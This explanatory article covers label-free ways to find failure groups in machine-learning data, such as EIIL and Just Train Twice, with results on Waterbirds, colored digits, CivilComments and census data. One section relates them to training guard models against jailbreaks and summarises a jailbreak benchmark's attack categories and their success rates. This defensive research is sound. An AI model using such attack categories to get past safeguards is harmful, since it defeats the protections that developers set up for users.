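# Inferring training environments without labels to find unlisted failure groups

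## Failure groups, environments and worst-group accuracy

A failure group is a set of inputs that share a feature and on which a machine-learning model does much worse than its average. If the group is small, the model's overall score can hide it completely. Remedies exist when someone has named the groups in advance and labelled every training example with its group, but often nobody has. Since about 2020, a line of research has tried to find such groups automatically by using a first model's biases and mistakes as clues, then training a second model that handles the groups better. The problem also arises in AI safety, where developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, but can only write training examples of the disguises they have thought of.

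### Waterbirds

The usual small example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. The model must classify each bird as a waterbird (such as a gull or a mallard) or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

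Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and an image's group label identifies which of the four it belongs to. The model doesn't have to predict this label, only the type of bird. The background is a spurious feature because it predicts the type of bird in the training data, but that relation changes in other data. The bird's own appearance is an invariant feature because it indicates the type of bird on any background. To break the link between background and bird type in the test set, Sagawa and colleagues put each type of bird on land and water equally often.

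They then trained a standard image network on the skewed data. It classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, and its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it did worst, was 60.0%. The average stays high because it weights each group by its share of the training set, where waterbirds on land make up just over 1%. Misclassifying all of them would lower a model's average by little more than one percentage point.

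The network had also fitted its training images perfectly, including the 56 awkward ones, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem, which showed up only on a test set with group labels.

### Colored digits and toxic comments

In Waterbirds the invariant feature is the better guide to the label, but the model may not use it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, built a harder case from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They labeled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels, so even a perfect reader of digits can be right only 75% of the time. Then they colored every digit red or green. Color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, which makes it a better guide than the digit during training, but it agrees only 10% of the time at test.

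An environment is a portion of the data in which a misleading feature predicts the answer to a different degree than it does in other portions. In the Colored MNIST (CMNIST) benchmark, color predicts the answer better than shape does in both training environments, so a model trained only for accuracy will rely on color. A network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

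CivilComments is closer to a real filtering task: the model must classify online comments as toxic or non-toxic. In the training data, mentions of certain demographic groups correlate with toxicity, so an ordinary model learns to treat the mention itself as a sign of toxicity and does poorly on non-toxic comments that contain one. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with eight identities (male, female, White, Black, LGBTQ, Muslim, Christian and other religion). Pairing each identity with toxic and non-toxic comments gives sixteen groups, which overlap because one comment can mention several identities.

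Group labels are expensive because someone has to read every comment and mark every identity in it. People also chose the sixteen groups beforehand, so worst-group accuracy over those groups might never reveal a model's failures on comments in a particular dialect or on a particular topic.

### Ordinary training and Group DRO

Ordinary training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimization or ERM, looks for the model with the lowest average loss:

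minimize over θ: (1/n) · Σᵢ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

Here θ is the model's adjustable parameters, n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ is its correct answer. The loss ℓ grows as the model's prediction gets further from that answer. Every example has equal weight, so 56 images among 4,795 have very little influence.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or Group DRO, replaces the average over everything with the average on whichever group is doing worst:

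minimize over θ: max over g in G of L(g; θ)

G is the list of groups, g is one of them, and L(g; θ) is the model's average loss on the training examples labeled g. In practice, the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues keeps a weight for each group, which rises while the group's loss is high. It scales each example's effect on the model by its group's weight.

Group DRO does not help much if the network can memorize the training set, because the training loss is then near zero on every group and no group stands out as the worst. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces where hair color correlates with gender, Group DRO and ordinary training both had 41.1% worst-group accuracy under default settings. Sagawa and colleagues first had to prevent memorization, either by ending training early or by penalizing large parameter values much more heavily than usual. After a wider search over such settings on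 Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training and 91.4% with Group DRO, while average accuracy was 97.0% with ordinary training and 93.5% with Group DRO.

A cruder method, which draws equally often from all four groups, reached 88.0%. So on Waterbirds most of the gain seems to come from having the group labels, and little from how the method uses them. But on a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, slightly below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while Group DRO reached 77.7%.

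The labels need not be perfect, either. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues withheld the gender label and supplied five other attributes: wearing lipstick, which is closely related to gender, and four distractors such as eyeglasses. Group DRO over all 64 resulting groups still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the true label and 37.8% for ordinary training. A rough list of attributes can therefore help a good deal if one of them is closely related to the attribute behind the failures, though here the researchers already knew that attribute was gender when they chose lipstick.

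### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization, or IRM, aims at something else. It tries to make the model use only features whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write the condition like this:

E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₁] = E[y | Φ(x) = h, e₂]

Φ(x) denotes the features the model extracts from the input x, and h is a particular value of those features. e₁ and e₂ are two environments, and E[y | …] is the average correct answer among the examples that meet the conditions after the bar. If two examples have the same features, the correct answer should be equally likely to be 1 whichever environment they come from.

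In the colored-digits example, suppose Φ extracts only color. Among digits of the color that goes with answer 1, the answer is 1 about 80% of the time in one environment and about 90% in the other, so the condition fails. If Φ extracts only shape, the condition holds, because the answer is 1 for 75% of the digits 5 to 9 in both environments. IRM should therefore reject color, even though color predicts the answer better than shape does.

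Nobody can check the condition exactly for every value of h in a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues turn it into a penalty:

minimize over Φ: Σₑ [ R(e; Φ) + λ · ‖∇w R(e; w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1.0

R(e; Φ) is the average loss in environment e. In this version Φ is the entire model, so its output is already a prediction. The number w is a dummy that multiplies that output. It stays fixed at 1, and the gradient ∇w measures how fast the loss in environment e would change if one nudged it. The setting λ decides how much the penalty counts against the ordinary loss. (Creager and colleagues write the same penalty without the square.)

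The dummy w tests whether the model's confidence is right in each environment. A model that uses color and trains on both environments together will learn to be about 85% confident. That is too confident for the 80% environment, where lowering w would reduce the loss, and not confident enough for the 90% environment, where raising w would reduce it. Both gradients are therefore nonzero, and the model incurs a penalty. For a model that uses shape, 75% is the right confidence in both environments, so changing w would not reduce the loss in either. The formula must also include the ordinary loss, because a model that ignored its input would also avoid the penalty.

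This penalty raised test accuracy on colored digits from 17.1% to 66.9%, close to the 73.0% of a network given the digits only in gray. However, the researchers built this dataset to suit the method. Creager and colleagues later noted that the mathematical guarantees need restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments. They also cited a careful comparison across image tasks in which neither IRM nor similar methods consistently beat ordinary training.

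How someone divides the data into groups matters as much as which method they then use. Group DRO and IRM can favor different models on the same data. If Group DRO's groups are the two environments in the digit data, it favors color, because a model that uses only color is right 80% of the time in the harder environment, while one that uses only shape is right 75% of the time. If the groups are instead the four combinations of color and answer, the color-only model scores zero on two of them.

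Group DRO must be given a group label g for every training example, and IRM must be given an environment label e. Creager and colleagues propose to infer the missing labels from the bias of a first model, while Liu and colleagues use a first model's mistakes instead of labels.

### Safety data and lists of attacks

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests by giving it examples of such requests with suitable replies. Many also add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens incoming requests or outgoing replies and needs its own training examples. Both sets of examples are safety data. Some people disguise harmful requests to get an answer anyway, and a prompt crafted to get past the safeguards is called a jailbreak. An attack class is a family of harmful requests that share a disguise or a kind of harm.

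Safety researchers have made long lists of these classes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses one from MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. The list sorts attacks by mechanism, and a separate list covers the kind of harm. Its four families (Perturbation, Encoding Abuse, Overt Carriers, and Composition & Ordering) divide into eight categories and then into seventeen leaves, the most specific entries. Each attack goes under exactly one leaf, according to its dominant mechanism.

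The benchmark tested eight models with downloadable weights on 264 harmful requests, first unchanged and then disguised. Disguising the requests raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to an average of 18.65%. The share was 35.7% for role-play and template attacks, 32.8% for wrapper and schema attacks, and between 12.0% and 14.9% for each of the encoding, direct-override and perturbation categories.

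The pattern resembles Waterbirds, with attack categories in place of backgrounds. The comparison is rough because the automated judge flagged as unsafe 37.9% of the responses that humans rated safe. Its errors may differ from one attack to the next, so some of the spread could come from the judge. Still, the spread is visible because each attack in the benchmark has a category label.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the list in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* does not cover every attack. They built it from a search of research papers, code repositories and practitioners' collections dating from 2015 to 2025. They drafted a tree, sorted every attack they had found into it, and revised the tree until each attack had one place. The list therefore covers all the attacks they collected, but they call exhaustive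 enumeration infeasible because strategies combine and each one can take many surface forms. They also deliberately left out whole areas, including attacks spread over several turns of a conversation.

*Guarding the Guardrails* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso et al., 2025) divides attacks differently, into fifty strategies in seven families, including impersonation, persuasion and cognitive overload. It argues that existing defenses rely on taxonomies too limited to capture the full diversity of attacks.

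The methodology paper has a procedure for attacks that fit no entry. The maintainers first try to sharpen the existing definitions. If the attack still doesn't fit, they write down what is new about it, propose a branch, look for other attacks that work the same way, and re-sort the whole collection with the new branch in the tree. They keep the branch only if it explains something the old tree did not. There is a faster route for attacks that suddenly become famous, and MLCommons (2026) plans periodic reviews as new strategies emerge.

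This is a sensible way to maintain a list, but every step begins after somebody has noticed the attack. Until then, developers who work from the list don't deliberately write training examples of it, and the benchmark doesn't measure it. Group DRO would not help. With the seventeen leaves as its groups, it would minimize the largest of seventeen losses, which would not include the loss on an eighteenth class. The model might still handle the new attack by generalizing from the others, but nobody would know whether it did.

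### Where an unlisted group can be

An unlisted group is a failure group that no one named or labelled during data collection. The new attack class is one, and so are the waterbirds on land if one deletes each image's background label. Whether the methods that work on the birds could also find the attack depends heavily on where the attack's examples are.

Unlisted failure groups may already be in the training data. Suppose the annotators of a safety data set marked a few dozen oddly disguised requests as harmful without noting that the disguise was the same each time. The data set would contain the inputs and the correct answers but not the group label, like Waterbirds without its background labels. Creager and colleagues and Liu and colleagues designed their methods for this situation.

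The failure groups may instead exist only in the live traffic of a deployed system. The training data then contains no examples of them, so re-dividing or re-weighting it cannot reveal them. The logs do contain examples, but without correct labels. A harmful request that the guard model missed looks like the harmless requests around it in the logs, and someone has to find it and judge it harmful before any model can learn from it.

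The attack may also not exist yet, because nobody has thought of it. Giving a group more weight does nothing when the group has no members. A developer can try to invent the attack before others do, or can train the model on features that should hold for harmful requests in general. The colored digits give the second idea some support. IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in an environment where color agreed with the answer only 10% of the time, though no training environment had agreement that low. This was possible because the reliability of color had varied in training, if only between 80% and 90%. IRM would have no such variation to learn from if a disguise's telltale feature never varied in the training data.

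## Environment Inference for Invariant Learning: splitting data by a model's bias

Creager and colleagues infer the missing environment labels with a method called Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). EIIL first trains an ordinary model, then searches for the split of the training data under which that model most violates the invariance condition. It then trains a new model on the resulting environments as if someone had labeled them by hand.

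### The search for environments

The first model, the reference model Φ̃, is trained in the ordinary way on the whole dataset, and then its parameters are frozen. Each training example i has a probability qᵢ(e₁) of belonging to environment e₁ and a probability 1 − qᵢ(e₁) of belonging to e₂. This is called a soft assignment because an example can belong partly to both environments. It lets a computer improve the split in small steps instead of trying every possible one.

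The loss in an environment now depends on q:

R̃(e; Φ̃, q) = (1/N) · Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · ℓ(Φ̃(xᵢ), yᵢ)

N is the number of training examples. An example with qᵢ(e) = 1 adds its full loss to environment e, and one with qᵢ(e) = 0.3 adds three tenths of it. The search looks for the q that makes the IRM penalty as large as possible:

maximize over q: Σₑ ‖∇w R̃(e; w·Φ̃, q)‖, at w = 1.0

IRM changes the model to reduce this penalty, while the search keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to increase it. The formula omits the ordinary loss because this stage doesn't train the model to predict anything.

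The q values start at random and rise or fall over thousands of small steps. The algorithm then randomly assigns each example to one environment according to its q value. The new model trains from scratch with IRM or Group DRO. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and the environments, but saw no benefit.

The search adds little time, since it adjusts only one number per training example. On Waterbirds, Group DRO alone took 4.716 hours, and the whole procedure took 4.737.

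### A worked example with 10,000 digits

Suppose someone pools the two training environments of the colored digits, discards the environment labels and takes 10,000 images. Color agrees with the label in 8,500 of them and disagrees in 1,500. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of the images in both groups, because color depends on the label and not on the digit's shape.

An ordinary model trained on these images relies on color and is about 85% confident. With the usual logarithmic loss, making it slightly more confident by raising w lowers the loss at a rate of 0.26 for each digit whose color agrees with its label, and raises it at a rate of 1.47 for each digit whose color disagrees. Over all 10,000 digits the two effects cancel, because more than five times as many digits agree as disagree. In a random split they nearly cancel within each half too, so the penalty is close to zero.

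To get a large penalty, the search has to separate the digits that favor more confidence from the digits that favor less. The best it can do is put all 8,500 in e₁ and all 1,500 in e₂:

| | e₁ | e₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8,500 | 1,500 |
| Color agrees with label | 8,500 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| Shape agrees with label | 6,375 (75%) | 1,125 (75%) |

The penalty is about 0.44 for this division and about 0.09 for the two environments that Arjovsky and colleagues built by hand.

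Color now predicts the label perfectly in one environment and is always wrong in the other, while shape is equally useful in both. IRM should therefore rely on shape. Group DRO should too, because a model that uses only color now gets every example in e₂ wrong.

Proposition 1 of Creager and colleagues gives the general result for an answer y and a spurious feature z that are each 0 or 1. If the reference model uses only z, the division that most violates the invariance condition puts the examples with y = z in e₁ and those with y ≠ z in e₂. Conversely, if the environments follow that division, a model that predicts from z alone violates the condition most.

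The proof uses a measure from research on algorithmic fairness, the group sufficiency gap:

Δ = average over x of | E[y | S(x), e₁] − E[y | S(x), e₂] |

S(x) is the model's score for input x, which here is z. In e₁, y always equals z, and in e₂ it always equals 1 − z. For either value of z, y therefore differs by 1 between the two environments, which is the largest possible gap because y lies between 0 and 1. For the hand-made digit environments, the gap is only 0.1, which gives IRM much weaker evidence that color is unreliable.

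A later experiment supports the claim that this division is good. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, split a colored-digit dataset exactly by whether color and label agree and used the two parts as training environments for IRM. They had flipped 20% of the labels, so a model that identified every digit correctly by shape would score 80%. IRM scored 77.8% on a test set where color still predicted the label well and 75.2% on one where color usually predicted the wrong label.

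### The binning shortcut

CivilComments has 269,038 training examples, and the gradient search takes longer to converge on a set that large, so Creager and colleagues devised a shortcut. They sort the examples into bins by the reference model's output, so that all examples in a bin have about the same predicted probability. Within a bin, the invariance condition requires the average correct answer to be the same in both environments. Putting every example whose answer is 1 in one environment and every example whose answer is 0 in the other violates this condition as much as possible, because the averages are then 1 and 0.

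If the reference model is very confident, nearly all its predictions fall into two bins, one near 1 and one near 0. In the bin near 1, the model is right about the examples whose answer is 1 and wrong about those whose answer is 0. In the bin near 0, the reverse is true. Putting the correct predictions from both bins in e₁ and the errors from both in e₂ gives the largest possible difference between the environments in each bin.

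On the colored digits, Creager and colleagues found that the shortcut split the data into the reference model's errors and its correct answers, and it reached 69.0% test accuracy against 68.4% for the full gradient search. *Just Train Twice* starts from the same split. The survey *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) uses it as the example of how EIIL divides data, though the method produces this split only when the reference model is confident.

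A weakness of the binning rule is that it doesn't fix which answer goes to which environment. Sending every example with answer 1 to e₁ in both bins satisfies the rule equally well, but the environments are then just the class labels. Since every answer in e₁ is 1 and every answer in e₂ is 0, whatever the input, no informative feature has the same relation to the answer in both environments, and IRM can learn nothing useful from them.

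Huang and colleagues saw this happen with their own method, EDNIL, which uses a network with several output branches to infer environments. They train it with an extra term that discourages environments from following the class labels. On census data with a planted bias, EDNIL scored 77.5% when the bias was reversed at test time. Without the extra term, the environments collapsed into the class labels and the score fell to 41.3%, close to the 40.7% from ordinary training.

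### Results on four datasets

Creager and colleagues tested EIIL on the three datasets already described and on a fourth, Adult-Confounded, which they made from 1994 US census records. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They resampled the records so that 94% of the men and 6% of the women in the training set earn more than that, then reversed those proportions in the test set. A model that infers a person's sex and predicts income from it does well on the training set and very badly on the test set.

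| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | Method with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (Group DRO) |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (Group DRO) |
| Adult-Confounded, test accuracy | 31.1% | 78.8% | none tested |

On the colored digits, the inferred environments did about as well as the hand-made ones. They scored 2.9 points higher, as the larger sufficiency gap would predict, but that difference is about the size of the variation between runs.

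Other methods that need no environment labels did not learn shape on this dataset. Learning from Failure, with its default setting, scored 90.0% at test, which is higher than a model using only shape can score. It had learned to predict the opposite of the label associated with each color in training, so it scored only 15.0% on the training data. A model can therefore score high on a reversed test set without having learned the invariant feature.

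On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose by 18 points, while average accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, from 97.3% to 96.9%. Most of the waterbirds on land and landbirds on water ended up in the same inferred environment. Creager and colleagues suggest that people could use such an environment to discover where a model fails, but leave that for future work.

This part of the method would matter most for finding an unlisted attack class. For a guard model, the analogous environment would contain the requests that an early version misjudged, and a person could read them to look for a shared disguise. With only two environments, this one would probably mix several attack classes with harmless requests that look suspicious and requests that an annotator mislabeled.

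On Adult-Confounded, EIIL also scored 78.8%, against 61.3% for adversarially reweighted learning, in which a second network learns which examples to weight more heavily. A further experiment tested the inferred environments and the IRM penalty separately. IRM with random environments scored 17.6%, and EIIL's environments without the IRM penalty scored 69.2%. The full method scored 79.8% in that comparison. Without the penalty, the environments affect training only because each environment's average loss counts equally, which gives examples in the smaller environment more weight. Much of the gain on this dataset seems to come from this reweighting, with the invariance penalty adding about ten more points.

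The CivilComments result means less than it appears to. Creager and colleagues tried several settings for the reference model and kept the one that led to the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. That setting produced a constant classifier, which gives the same answer to every comment. Its errors are all the comments of one class, so the inferred environments were "toxic" and "non-toxic". These environments were still of some use because the final model was trained with Group DRO, not IRM, and Group DRO used them to keep the model from neglecting whichever class it did worse on. But the method revealed nothing about comments that mention particular identities.

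Even that benefit may be fragile. In *Discovering Environments with XRM*, Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) ran Group DRO on CivilComments with class labels as the groups and no group labels for tuning. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 67.2% for ordinary training.

Several of the original results also depended on labels indirectly, through the choice of settings. The CivilComments experiments used worst-group validation accuracy to choose settings for every method. The Waterbirds settings came from Sagawa and colleagues, who had used a validation set with less group imbalance than the training set. For Adult-Confounded, each method got 20 trial evaluations on the test distribution and kept its best setting. The comparisons between methods are fair because all of them had the same information, but Creager and colleagues acknowledge that the results are optimistic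 because such validation data are usually missing in practice.

### When the reference model learns the right feature

Proposition 1 assumes that the reference model uses only the spurious feature. To test what happens when it doesn't, Creager and colleagues varied the share of flipped labels in the colored digits. Color is based on the label after flipping, so it predicts that label correctly 85% of the time on average, whatever the share. Shape becomes more accurate as the share falls. Below 15%, shape predicts the label better than color does, and an ordinary model increasingly learns shape instead.

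EIIL matched or beat IRM trained on hand-made environments when more than 20% of the labels were flipped. Between 10% and 20%, it was worse than IRM but better than ordinary training. Below 10%, it failed, while ordinary training did well.

To see why, suppose in the earlier example that only 5% of the labels are flipped and the reference model has learned shape. It gets 9,500 of 10,000 digits right, and its 500 errors are the digits with flipped labels. Splitting the digits by error creates one environment where shape always agrees with the label and another where it never does, while color agrees with the label for 85% of the digits in each. IRM then keeps color and discards shape, so the method turns a good model into a bad one.

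Creager and colleagues replaced the reference model with a hand-written rule that uses only color, and EIIL then did well at every level of label noise. This confirmed that the reference model had caused the problem. In a separate regression task, they built reference models that mixed the spurious and the invariant feature in known proportions, and EIIL gave good results only when the spurious feature dominated.

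Safety data could produce the same failure. If a guard model has already learned to judge what a request asks for, many of its remaining errors may be annotators' mistakes. Environments built from those errors would make the content of a request look unreliable, and a superficial feature such as length or tone could look stable by comparison. A developer would need some reason to believe the guard model relies on a shortcut before using its errors this way.

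### Stopping the reference model early

Waterbirds falls between the two extremes because an ordinary model uses both the background and the bird. A fully trained network also fits every training image, which leaves few errors for the search to use. Creager and colleagues found that training the reference model for a single epoch, or one pass through the training data, gave better environments than training it for longer. They suspected that a network learns easy features like background color first.

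*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) supports this with a theorem. It analyzes a simplified model of the data in which the spurious and invariant features are cleanly separate, and approximates the network's training by a simpler process that can be solved mathematically. In that setting, the network learns the spurious feature faster early in training, so that feature dominates its output. The argument applies when the spurious feature is common in the data and stronger than the invariant one, so a rare or subtle spurious feature may not be learned early.

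Developers must still decide when to stop training the reference model, and ordinary validation accuracy can favor the wrong choice. Huang and colleagues tested EIIL on Waterbirds using reference models trained for 100 and 500 steps. Validation accuracy, on data with the same bias as the training set, was 94.7% with the 100-step model and 95.8% with the 500-step model, so a developer without group labels would pick the latter. But the test results differed sharply, and Huang and colleagues warn that the better-fitted reference model can make EIIL fail.

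Pezeshki and colleagues make the same criticism of this whole family of methods. In their Waterbirds experiment, inferring groups from a model's errors gave 79% worst-group accuracy when the first model's training stopped at exactly the right moment, and 68% when it did not stop early.

### Independent tests

Other researchers have since run EIIL without group labels for tuning, and it no longer outperformed ordinary training on Waterbirds. Huang and colleagues measured 68.6% accuracy for EIIL on waterbirds on land, against 72.8% for ordinary training. EIIL's score also varied much more from run to run, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points against 1.0. Pezeshki and colleagues report a similar comparison, with 64.5% for EIIL and 66.4% for ordinary training.

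The gains on datasets with a strong planted bias held up better. Huang and colleagues found that EIIL scored 63.1% on colored digits with the color relation reversed, compared with 21.7% for ordinary training. On their version of Adult-Confounded, it scored 70.2% against 40.7%. But when they weakened the link between color and label in the training data, EIIL began to fail on the digits too, because the reference model no longer relied on color alone.

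"Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" also tests a text dataset whose bias arose by accident. In SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the second sentences had habits of wording that often reveal the answer, so a model can do well without reading the first sentence. On examples where those habits point to the wrong answer, ordinary training scored 52.6% and EIIL 51.7%.

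Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, found larger drops in performance with EIIL. They used the same census records as Adult-Confounded, but without planting a reversed correlation. They trained on Black men and non-Black women and tested on all four combinations of race and sex. Worst-group accuracy was 69.9% for EIIL and 78.5% for ordinary training. They also trained models to predict house prices on houses built before 1950 and tested them on later ones. Mean squared error in the worst period was 0.93 for EIIL and 0.64 for ordinary training. On a task with celebrity faces, EIIL scored slightly higher than ordinary training (49.5% against 47.1%), but the difference was smaller than the variation between runs.

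A likely explanation is that the census and housing tasks contain no single misleading clue for the reference model to rely on. Its errors would then be mostly on examples that are hard or noisy for many reasons, but the search would still split the data in a way that makes the model's useful features look unreliable.

The text results are the most relevant to safety data, and they are not encouraging. EIIL did not help on SNLI, and its gain on CivilComments came from the class labels. A developer who suspects one strong shortcut, for example that a guard model flags requests based only on a few alarming words, has a problem closer to the colored digits and so has better reason to try EIIL. If the developer has no idea what the guard model relies on, the problem is closer to the census and housing tasks.

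### Using a fully trained model

If it is hard to pick the right moment to stop training, a signal that works after training would be useful. Kumar (2026) proposes one in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*. A fully trained network classifies typical Waterbirds images by a shared rule based on the background but has to memorize the exceptions one by one. Kumar reasoned that memorized answers should be more fragile, so he blurred each training image and checked whether the network's prediction changed.

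It changed for 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images, 169 of which were true exceptions. Kumar then divided each class of bird into flagged and unflagged images and retrained, sampling equally from the four groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the same procedure with true group labels. He used no group labels to choose which images to flag and did not have to stop the reference model early.

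This is one run on one dataset, and Kumar did not test other strengths of blur. The choice of blur may also rely on some knowledge of the shortcut, because blur removes fine detail such as feathers but keeps color and coarse structure, which are much of what distinguishes a lake from a forest. To try the same test on a guard model, a developer would have to change the text in a way that keeps the shortcut and disturbs the rest, which is difficult without knowing what the shortcut is.

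## Just Train Twice: retraining on the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice (JTT) also separates the examples that the reference model gets wrong from the rest. Liu and colleagues then repeat those examples many times in the training set and train an ordinary model on it, rather than treating the two parts as environments.

### Two rounds of training

In the first round, the reference model trains in the ordinary way for a small number of epochs, T. Every training example that it then misclassifies goes into the error set, E. In the second round, a new model trains on all the data with a weighted loss:

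minimize over θ: λ · Σ(i in E) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ) + Σ(i not in E) ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The multiplier λ sets how many times each example in the error set appears per epoch. Every other example appears once, so λ = 1 gives ordinary training. Liu and colleagues chose 60 epochs and a multiplier of 100 for Waterbirds, one epoch and a multiplier of 50 for CelebA, and two epochs and a multiplier of 6 for two text datasets.

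As with EIIL, the reference model's training has to stop early, because a fully trained model would leave the error set almost empty. On Waterbirds, the final model's worst-group accuracy was high when the reference model trained for 40 to 60 epochs, and it dropped with too few or too many.

The text datasets were CivilComments and MultiNLI, which has the same sentence-pair task as SNLI. In MultiNLI, words such as "no" and "never" in the second sentence are a spurious feature because they often appear in training pairs labeled as contradictions.

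| Worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO, though it used no group labels on the training examples. But it lowered average accuracy by about four points, and by nearly eight on CelebA. Liu and colleagues also note that on CivilComments, simply balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels did about as well as Group DRO.

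### Baselines and tuning

The apparent size of these gains depends on how carefully researchers tune the ordinary model. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60.0% in the first experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, 72.6% in the JTT comparison, and 69.8% in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen, 2022). The Group DRO figure varies too. The 91.4% comes from a version adjusted to fit small groups more closely. Without the adjustment, Nguyen and colleagues report 86.0%, slightly below JTT.

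Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tuned every method equally. They tried 50 random combinations of settings per method and dataset, ran each five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on labeled validation data. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 85.5% for ordinary training and 85.6% for JTT. Averaged over four datasets, it was 73.5% for ordinary training and 74.1% for JTT. A method that draws equally often from each class, and like JTT trains without group labels, averaged 76.2% and took about half as long per epoch as JTT.

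JTT clearly beat ordinary training on only one of the four, CivilComments, by 67.8% to 61.3%, where class balancing reached 67.5%. Much of JTT's apparent advantage may therefore come from choosing its settings with group-labeled validation data, which also helps ordinary training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached a related conclusion in *Change is Hard* after training more than 10,000 models to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. They found that existing methods helped with some kinds of shift between groups but not with others.

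Without those validation labels, JTT does badly. When Liu and colleagues chose its settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Choosing by average accuracy favors longer training and weaker penalties on large parameters, which make it easier for a network to memorize the exceptions. Idrissi and colleagues found that the same change lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.6 points for ordinary training and 19.7 for JTT, leaving JTT about three points below ordinary training.

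The labeled validation set can be small. JTT still reached 86.9% with a tenth of the Waterbirds validation images (119), though only 76.0% with a twentieth. But labeling even 119 images requires knowing what the groups are, and nobody knows this for an unlisted group. Researchers have since looked for ways to tune without group labels.

### What the error set contains

Liu and colleagues used the group labels, which JTT itself never saw in training, to check which examples the reference model had gotten wrong. On Waterbirds, the error set had 87.5% recall for the worst group, meaning that it caught 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Its precision was 19.1%, so about four in five of its images came from other groups. The rest of its contents follow from the ratios they report and the size of each group:

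| Group | Training images | In the error set | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 69 | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 1% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, even though their background matches the correct label. Liu and colleagues think the reference model misclassifies these images because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training set, which biases it toward predicting "landbird". Including the images helps, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%.

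Such a mixed set works because repeating each of its images 100 times removes most of the background's value as a clue to the type of bird. In the original data, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds have water behind them. After the repetition, those shares are about 75% and 64%. Waterbirds on land also grow from 1% of the training data to about 16%.

A swap test supports the idea that the proportions of the groups in the error set matter more than the particular images. Liu and colleagues replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, and worst-group accuracy was still 86.0%. Accuracy fell when they instead kept only the numbers of images with matching and mismatched backgrounds the same. Most birds on matching backgrounds are landbirds on land, so this swap would have replaced many of the waterbirds on water with landbirds and undone the correction for the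 rarer class.

Even a perfect list of the exceptions doesn't guarantee a better result. When the researchers used the true labels to upweight exactly the birds on mismatched backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 75.9%, well below JTT's.

Kumar argues that low precision may do little harm because recall matters more. Giving extra weight to an ordinary image that the model already handles well has little downside, but the model will keep doing badly on a rare image that gets no extra weight. His own test for fragile predictions flagged nearly twice as many images as there were exceptions, yet after retraining, accuracy on the two majority groups fell by less than two points.

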